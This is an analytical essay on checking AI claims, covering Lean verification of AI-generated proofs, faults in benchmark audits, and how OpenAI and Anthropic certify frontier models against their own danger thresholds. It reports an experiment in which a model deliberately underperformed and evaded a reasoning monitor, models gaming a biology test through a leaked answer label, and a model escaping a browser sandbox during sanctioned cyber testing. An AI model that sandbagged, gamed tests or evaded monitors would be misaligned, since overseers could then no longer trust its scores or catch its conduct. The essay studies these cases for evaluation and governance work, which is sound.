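A proof checker such as Lean is probably the best stopping point available. The author writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel verifies that each step follows from the rules, regardless of how fluent the writing is. Formalization used to be very slow, but models have made it faster. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's model took 88 hours to develop a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and 17 more to formalize and verify it.

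This leaves people with much less to check, though it doesn't end the regress. The Lean version of the paper in *PaperFormalizer* (2026) is about 26,000 lines long. Nobody has to read most of them, because the system lists each assumption of a formal theorem beside the matching assumption in the paper, and the author confirms that they correspond. People still have to trust the definitions, the theorem statement and the kernel, which many other projects also rely on.

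Lean's kernel accepts whatever axioms the author adds. Lean also lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, though it marks the result as incomplete. A program can find both. Checking whether the formal statement means what the author intended is harder. For instance, 2 − 3 equals 0 in Lean's natural numbers, so a valid proof of a formula that uses subtraction may not prove what the same formula means on paper.

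*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes a project to formalize the main theorems of papers in a leading journal. To catch mistranslations, the project instructs an AI auditor to look for an easy proof or disproof of each formal statement. The published theorems are hard, so an easy proof suggests that the formal version is weaker than the original, and a disproof suggests that it is false. But a mistranslation that is as hard to prove as the original would pass this test, so people still have to compare the formal statements with the originals. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) is a benchmark for this kind of comparison.

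The danger is greatest when one model writes both the informal and formal versions of a proof. In August 2026 OpenAI released proofs of ten long-standing problems in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. According to the human audit, OpenAI's model produced the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with its help, and then the model formalized the results. The project's records list no "sorry" in any of the ten main results, but if the model had misread a problem, it could have made the same mistake in Lean. The audit therefore treats the match between the printed mathematics and the formal version as an essential part of the assessment.

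Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), published in late November, reports that about 42% of the main October results had Lean proofs. OpenAI had warned that some of the others might contain errors. One day after the release, it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. It also revised 14 others, in some cases repairing a proof or correcting a statement.

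The accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credited an internal audit, while Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts. The difference matters for judging how good OpenAI's own checks are.

The three withdrawals out of 722 count only what someone had found within a day, so they don't establish an error rate of 0.4%. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some proofs without a Lean check to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Alex Townsend of Cornell thinks OpenAI should have announced the formally verified manuscripts first. That seems right, because experts could then have spent their limited time checking statements rather than searching hundreds of proofs for errors a computer could find.

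No proof checker can establish that a result is new. In 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems from a website of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that "open" on that site meant only that Thomas Bloom, who runs it, didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed. The announcement would have been wrong even if the proof checker Lean had certified all ten proofs.

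### Who audits the audit?

Audits of benchmarks are open to the same doubt as the benchmarks themselves. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, examine a common kind of audit in which auditors change the test items and see how the score changes. On a bookkeeping test, relabelling the options from A–D to 1–4 should make no difference to a model's answers, while changing the amount on an invoice should. If the answers change with the labels but not with the amount, something is wrong with the test.

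They ran such an audit on five safety benchmarks with two small open-weight models and recorded everything that went wrong in their own software. One edit was meant to relabel the answer options, but the scoring program never read the changed field. On two of the benchmarks, every question meant to be relabelled therefore reached the model unchanged, and the audit would have reported perfect stability without testing it.

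In another case, the program recognized only 44% of one model's answers and marked the rest wrong. On CrowS-Pairs, a test for stereotypes, the program treated the stereotyped sentence in each pair as the correct one, so a model that almost always preferred the stereotype scored 99% and appeared very fair.

The team introduced one of the faults while repairing another. The new scoring method for ToxiGen, a test on hate speech, looked for two possible answers among the model's 50 most likely next words. Usually neither was there, so the program fell back on a default, and the score stayed the same when the questions changed. The team noticed only because they inspected the underlying probabilities after a rerun, and a reader could not have spotted the fault from the final figures.

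Other faults are in the interpretation of results. BBQ, a test for social bias, includes questions that a fair model should answer the same way whichever group the people described belong to. If a model's answers don't change, the model may be fair or the test may be failing to measure anything, and reprogramming the grader can't settle which.

Li and colleagues then set six conditions that an audit result must meet to count as confirmed. None of their ten combinations of model and benchmark qualified. This is not evidence against the benchmarks, because two of the conditions were still only proposals and no result could have met them. The study also covers only two models and one team's software, so it shows that these faults can happen but not how common they are.

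Their main recommendation is that auditors publish a log of faults, recording how they found each one, what the wrong figure looked like, how much the correction changed it, and whether the fault arose during a repair. OpenAI's mathematics repository partly does this by keeping earlier versions of corrected manuscripts public. A log gives outsiders something definite to check, but it can contain only the faults that someone noticed.

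Two independent audits would allow a rough estimate of the others. If the first finds n₁ faults, the second finds n₂, and m of them are the same, the total is approximately

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

We can estimate the total number of faults from the overlap between two audits, as ecologists do when they count fish. If one audit finds 10 faults and the other finds 8, with 4 in common, the estimated total is 10 × 8 / 4 = 20. The audits have found 14 different faults between them, so about 6 remain. The formula assumes that a fault found by one audit is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. If both auditors rely on similar language models, they will tend to find and miss the same faults, and the estimate will be too low.

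## Who may certify a frontier model

Each grader can be checked by another, but someone must eventually decide whether a model is safe enough to release. For the most capable models, that is usually the company that built them. OpenAI and Anthropic define their own levels of dangerous capability, test their models against them and judge the results. ISO's terminology classes the resulting statements as declarations rather than certificates.

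### How OpenAI declared a model Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, from start to finish, when given only a general goal. A hardened system is one whose makers have strengthened its defences.

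On 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it hadn't yet released. By 1 September, it had concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the threshold. It released the model two days later.

The benchmark scores alone would have been weak evidence. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. OpenAI suspects that Astra remembered some of them. On one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different one it recalled. OpenAI then assembled a new set of 20 flaws that became public only after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test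 it found two flaws that nobody had reported.

OpenAI's security experts also told Astra to break into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. They could supervise it for safety and check its results, but they couldn't give it ideas. After 29 hours, Astra escaped the browser's sandbox, the barrier that keeps a web page away from the rest of the computer. The experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of its normal protections, so they asked Astra to attack the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. Astra gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary account in less than 12 hours.

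Irregular, an outside security company that worked with OpenAI, ran its own tests. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database, a browser and a mobile device. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and its browser test ran with the sandbox switched off.

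The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict. OpenAI gave Astra web access and up to 64 subagents, whereas Irregular kept it off the public internet. There were also only seven Elite challenges, and failing all of them is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of up to 35% on such challenges.

Irregular's tests therefore support much of OpenAI's claim, but not the part about hardened systems. For that part, readers depend on OpenAI's own experiments. OpenAI claims "many" such systems, but its system card describes only two targets. OpenAI uses softer words in its public summaries. Its vice president of research, Amelia Glaese, told reporters that Astra could exploit flaws across "many well-protected systems" (quoted in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

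OpenAI withheld the products' names because some of the flaws may still be unfixed. That is reasonable, but it prevents outsiders from repeating the test. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that a developer in this position give the details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish that body's statement with the results. The makers of the browser and the operating system could also confirm the flaws, since OpenAI reported them.

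The designation is credible even without such a statement, because classifying the model as Critical obliged OpenAI to apply stronger safeguards, both during development and before release. If OpenAI had wanted to avoid them, it could have cited Irregular's finding on hardened targets. Having built the world's most dangerous hacking model has some advertising value, but probably not enough to explain the designation.

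### The judgements that allowed the release

OpenAI also had to decide whether its safeguards were good enough, and this time it had an interest in concluding that they were. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. For Astra, the group worked from an internal report on the safeguards. Only a summary of that report is public.

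One figure in OpenAI's announcement shows how much judgement this takes. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of prompts designed to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each trick had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who tried ten would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI also has classifiers that block harmful requests and staff who investigate suspicious accounts, among other defences, so the real risk should be lower, but there is no pass mark for how low it has to be. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* complained in 2025 that it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for safeguards against misuse.

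A stricter clause in the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In August it paused all internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet its new security controls and held back some large training runs until 28 August, but it continued smaller-scale work. This satisfies the clause if the new controls counted as a Critical standard. OpenAI decided that they did, having written both the clause and the controls itself.

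Conclusions that a model falls below a threshold also favour the developer. OpenAI found that Astra was not Critical in biology and not even High in AI self-improvement. Astra missed the pass marks on all four biology tests, though the marks are debatable. In one test, the model had to predict how mutations change the activity of a human protein. OpenAI set the pass mark at 0.60, where 1 is perfect prediction, after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and acknowledged that choosing a number was difficult. Astra scored 0.40. It came closest on a test about packaging viruses used in gene therapy, scoring 0.528 against a mark of 0.600.

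In the biology tests for High, the lower capability level, how OpenAI counted refusals mattered more than the exact pass mark. Astra scored 63.3% on 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, equivalent to 38 correct answers. The pass mark was 80%, the score of a panel of experts answering by consensus. But Astra had refused many questions, and its score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted refusals as correct. OpenAI cautiously used the higher figure and treated Astra as High.

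Any certificate that depends on a low score is less convincing if the model can deliberately do badly without being caught, whoever issues it. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had failed on purpose. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that covertly underperformed. Astra was following instructions in this experiment, so the result isn't evidence that it held back in the real tests.

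### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic divides chemical and biological weapons in much the same way as OpenAI. A model reaches its CB-1 threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it could significantly help a team with expert support make and use novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

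The two companies have used similar evidence. In a 2025 trial for its Claude 4 models, Anthropic asked people to draft plans for acquiring biological weapons. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic couldn't rule out that the model had crossed the threshold then in force, an earlier version of CB-1, so it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. McCaslin and colleagues call such trials valuable but warn that their value may be limited if outsiders can't scrutinize the methods.

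CB-2 leaves more to interpretation. Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, yet judged that it hadn't crossed CB-2. Both can be true, because a model might make skilled people much faster at producing known weapons without helping them invent worse ones. But the distinction depends on how experts imagine an attack that nobody has attempted, and Anthropic didn't need any outside body to agree before its judgement took effect.

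Anthropic's threshold for AI research is a sustained doubling of the speed of progress. That is easier to state than to measure. If models speed up a share f of the work by a factor s, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If models do 60% of a company's research work six times as fast, overall progress doubles. If they speed up only half of the work, progress can't quite double, however fast they get. A benchmark can help estimate the speedup on the tasks it contains, but the share of the work that models speed up depends on how the company's researchers spend their time, including time waiting for computers, and only the company has those records.

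OpenAI's threshold for High in this area is just as hard to test from outside. The model must have the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024. As part of its evidence, OpenAI gave Astra 41 real bugs from its own experiments, each of which had taken researchers hours or days to fix. Astra solved 32 of them (78%), which OpenAI judged to be below the High level. An outsider could check the count but would have trouble deciding how many bugs a model must solve to show that it is as useful as such an assistant.

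### Why developers judge themselves, and why that is risky

Developers know things about their models that outsiders don't. OpenAI read transcripts and discovered that some versions of its model had inferred the number of correct answers in a biology test from a software label, "single_true". An evaluator who saw only the scores would have missed this. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had limited time to measure abilities that could help Astra evade monitoring, such as control over what it writes in its reasoning, and couldn't complete its tests of the model as an agent. In AISI's long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning were missing. AISI didn't directly test whether Astra evades monitors, and it made no claim about how well monitoring works on the model overall.

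Speed is another advantage. Only 27 days passed between OpenAI's first warning about Astra and Astra's release. An outside body starting from nothing would have struggled to do the same work in that time.

These are good reasons to involve the developer in testing, but they don't show that the developer should make the final decision. Outsiders can do much more when a company gives them access. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested a non-public version of Astra that was trained not to refuse requests. OpenAI was also partly responsible for the shortage of time, because it set the release date.

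Aviation shows what can go wrong when certifiers are competent and authorized but not independent. American law allows the Federal Aviation Administration to delegate part of an aircraft's certification to the manufacturer's employees, who know the design best. During the development of Boeing's 737 MAX, a test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to a failure of a new flight-control system, and Boeing noted that such a delay could be catastrophic. A congressional investigation found that Boeing employees authorized to act for the regulator knew about this and didn't report it. Two of the aircraft later crashed, killing 346 people.

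A company that writes its own thresholds can also change them. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a dangerous capability because it didn't fit the company's definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi found that argument "entirely unpersuasive". Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began rewriting the framework again in August 2026, after Astra had come close to the Critical threshold.

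In February 2026, Anthropic made a larger change to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which had committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The new version no longer requires a pause when Anthropic has no significant lead over its competitors, and relies more on published plans and risk reports.

Not every revision is made in bad faith. As with revised grading criteria, a revision should be judged by whether the reason for it would still hold if the model had scored differently. OpenAI's reason for retiring the biology test with the leaked label clearly would. OpenAI also left the wording of its Critical cyber threshold almost unchanged from 2025 until Astra reached it, removing only the phrase "tool-augmented". Anthropic's reason, that stopping alone would only give the lead to less careful rivals, doesn't depend on a particular score either, and it may be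 correct. But it makes the decision to pause depend on how far behind competitors are, so readers can no longer infer that a model is safe enough from the fact that Anthropic didn't pause.

Developers sometimes decide against their own interests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company has held back GPT-6.1 Astra and now requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage of development. However, the post says the decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, and a certifier's client would expect that review to be mandatory.

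### Laboratories, certifiers and accreditors

Industries that make kettles or lifts divide the work of certification among separate bodies. A testing laboratory measures whether a kettle's handle gets too hot. A certifier decides whether the results meet the standard and issues the certificate. An accreditation body checks that the laboratory and the certifier are competent and impartial, and can withdraw its recognition if they aren't.

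Accreditation bodies evaluate one another. For example, a team from several countries visits the British body, watches its assessors at work and reports to the other members of an international agreement. Members that pass accept one another's accreditations, so a certificate issued in one member's country is accepted in the others. In the European Union, each country has a single national accreditation body, which must not make a profit or compete with the bodies it accredits.

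The chain ends with this circle of peers, who could in theory all be wrong together. People trust it partly because governments recognize these bodies, and partly because a member that accepted bad work would make every other member's certificates less credible. There are also checks from outside the chain. Organizers send the same sample to many laboratories and compare their measurements, and people complain when a kettle with a faulty handle burns them.

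Evaluators of AI models could borrow the comparison between laboratories. The Astra system card happens to contain a small example. OpenAI and SecureBio both ran SecureBio's test of virology troubleshooting, which has 322 questions. OpenAI reported 55.8%, or 63.1% if refusals count as correct, while SecureBio reported 57.8% and left refusals out. OpenAI's figures imply that Astra refused about 7.3% of the questions. Leaving those out gives

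55.8 / (100 − 7.3) ≈ 60.2%

which is within three points of SecureBio's result, a difference that chance could easily explain. Agreement of this kind gives outsiders a reason to trust OpenAI's measurement, though it says nothing about whether the questions are a good test of the danger.

The rest of the system for certifying consumer products would be harder to apply to frontier models. An accreditor needs a settled standard to assess a testing laboratory against, and developers are still replacing their tests every few months. The most useful criticism of a product such as a kettle comes from customers it has burned, and there is no equivalent when the danger is a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

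Even a mature certification system can fail. For years, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of medical silicone, while the German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved its quality system. TÜV Rheinland was a separate company with a legal mandate, but it audited paperwork and procedures, and the manufacturer hid the industrial silicone before the auditors visited. French inspectors exposed the fraud in 2010 through an on-site inspection. In 2017, the EU's highest court ruled that such certifiers had no general duty to test devices or make unannounced inspections unless there were signs that something was wrong.

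### Degrees of independence

Srivastava proposes R-BED, a method that grades independence by how far removed the people who produce the evidence are from those who build or run the system.

| Level | Who produces the evidence | Example for the bookkeeping model |
|---|---|---|
| I0 | The team that builds or operates the system | The engineers who trained it |
| I1 | Another team in the same reporting line | Testers under the same head of engineering |
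| I2 | An independent function with its own reporting line | Internal auditors who report to the board |
| I3 | An outside party with no commercial dependence on the outcome | A publicly funded institute |

Where a failure could do severe or irreversible harm, level I0 evidence alone isn't enough, and whoever approves the system must not be the owner of either the evaluation or the business. OpenAI's arrangement for Astra would have trouble meeting the second requirement, because the leadership that approved the safeguards also runs the business that sells the model. Oversight by a board committee helps, but the rule applies to whoever approves the system.

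Srivastava grades the evidence for safeguards separately. A safeguard is at L0 if it exists and is on record, L1 if its design has also been reviewed, and L2 if it has also met its targets in tests. It reaches L3 only when a party at I2 or I3 has verified the evidence. Astra's refusal rate, measured by the team responsible for it, could be L2 at most.

An outside company that developers pay doesn't fit neatly into any of the four levels. It is separate from the developer, but if it needs the developer's next contract, it has a commercial reason to be lenient, so it falls short of I3. Financial auditing has the same well-known weakness, as does product certification, where the manufacturer usually chooses and pays the certifier.

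Srivastava adds that independence "qualifies evidence; it does not make it correct". TÜV Rheinland was wrong despite being more independent than anyone on the implant maker's staff, while OpenAI itself raised well-founded doubts about Astra's perfect ExploitBench score. A higher level of independence removes one reason to distrust a result, but someone still has to ask whether the test measured the right thing.

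Independent testing also needs money. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that private companies will spend too little on good tests because most of the benefit goes to others. If spending I million dollars on a test is worth 20√I million dollars to society, the best amount to spend is $100 million, but a company that captures half of that value would maximize its own return by spending only $25 million. Esposito and Zhang propose public funding and independent governance, with questions kept secret so that developers can't train on them, and procedures made public so that outsiders can see how the testers work. They also warn that whoever controls the benchmarks has power over how AI progress is portrayed. Their evidence on the price of expert labour comes from micro1, which supplies such labour, so the evidence deserves some of the same caution.

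### What current arrangements ask of evaluators

European law goes furthest in giving outsiders a mandate to evaluate models. Under the EU AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model that poses a "systemic risk" must evaluate it. The Act's code of practice, which companies sign voluntarily to show that they comply, also asks them to use independent outside evaluators with expertise in the particular risk and experience of testing models. There are exceptions, including for a developer that has searched and found nobody qualified. The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it gained its enforcement powers over these models in August 2026. The developer can't withdraw the Commission's mandate, but this is a power to investigate, and the Commission doesn't have to approve each model before release.

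The Act treats "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, differently. Most makers may assess their own systems, but some need an assessment by an outside body that a national authority has checked for competence and independence. These rules resemble those for kettles, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but it doesn't require them to use any.

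The main nationwide arrangement in the United States is a voluntary accord that six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed at the White House in September 2026. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and oversight by a board committee. An external auditor goes further than self-assessment, but the accord isn't legally enforceable, so a company can end the auditor's mandate whenever it wants.

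The same month, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as pilot assessors. They are to examine the alignment of OpenAI's models, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. All four specialize in studying AI models, so there is little doubt about their competence, and working on site should remove some of the obstacles that AISI met.

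The assessors' independence depends on the details of their arrangement with OpenAI. OpenAI's protocols rightly cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and the publication of findings, but the assessors still work at the invitation of the company they assess. Their report of a serious problem is less valuable to the public if OpenAI can block it. Embedded assessors may also find it harder to write an unwelcome report after sharing an office with the developer's staff for months.

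The first version of OpenAI's framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, already mentioned third-party auditing. The four pilot assessors arrived almost three years later, more than two months after the release of the first Critical model. The people with the best access to Astra had the largest stake in the result, and the outsiders who tested it had no power over its release.

### The panel that was to verify AGI

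Microsoft and OpenAI once agreed to let outsiders decide an even harder question, whether OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). Some terms of their partnership had long been set to change when that happened, and OpenAI could have gained a great deal by declaring it early. In October 2025 the companies announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any such declaration. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first.

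This solved the problem of mandate, because both companies had agreed in advance to accept the result despite having opposite interests in it. The certifiers' competence was less clear, because the announcement named no experts and gave no test. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which would call for evidence from hundreds of occupations. According to press reports, an earlier agreement between the companies had used a threshold of $100 billion in profits, which an accountant could verify.

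The panel seems to have lost its purpose before it judged anything. In April 2026 the companies revised their agreement so that OpenAI's payments continue until 2030 regardless of its technological progress, and Microsoft's licence runs until 2032. When OpenAI cited Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 in September, the payments no longer depended on whether anyone agreed that Astra was AGI.
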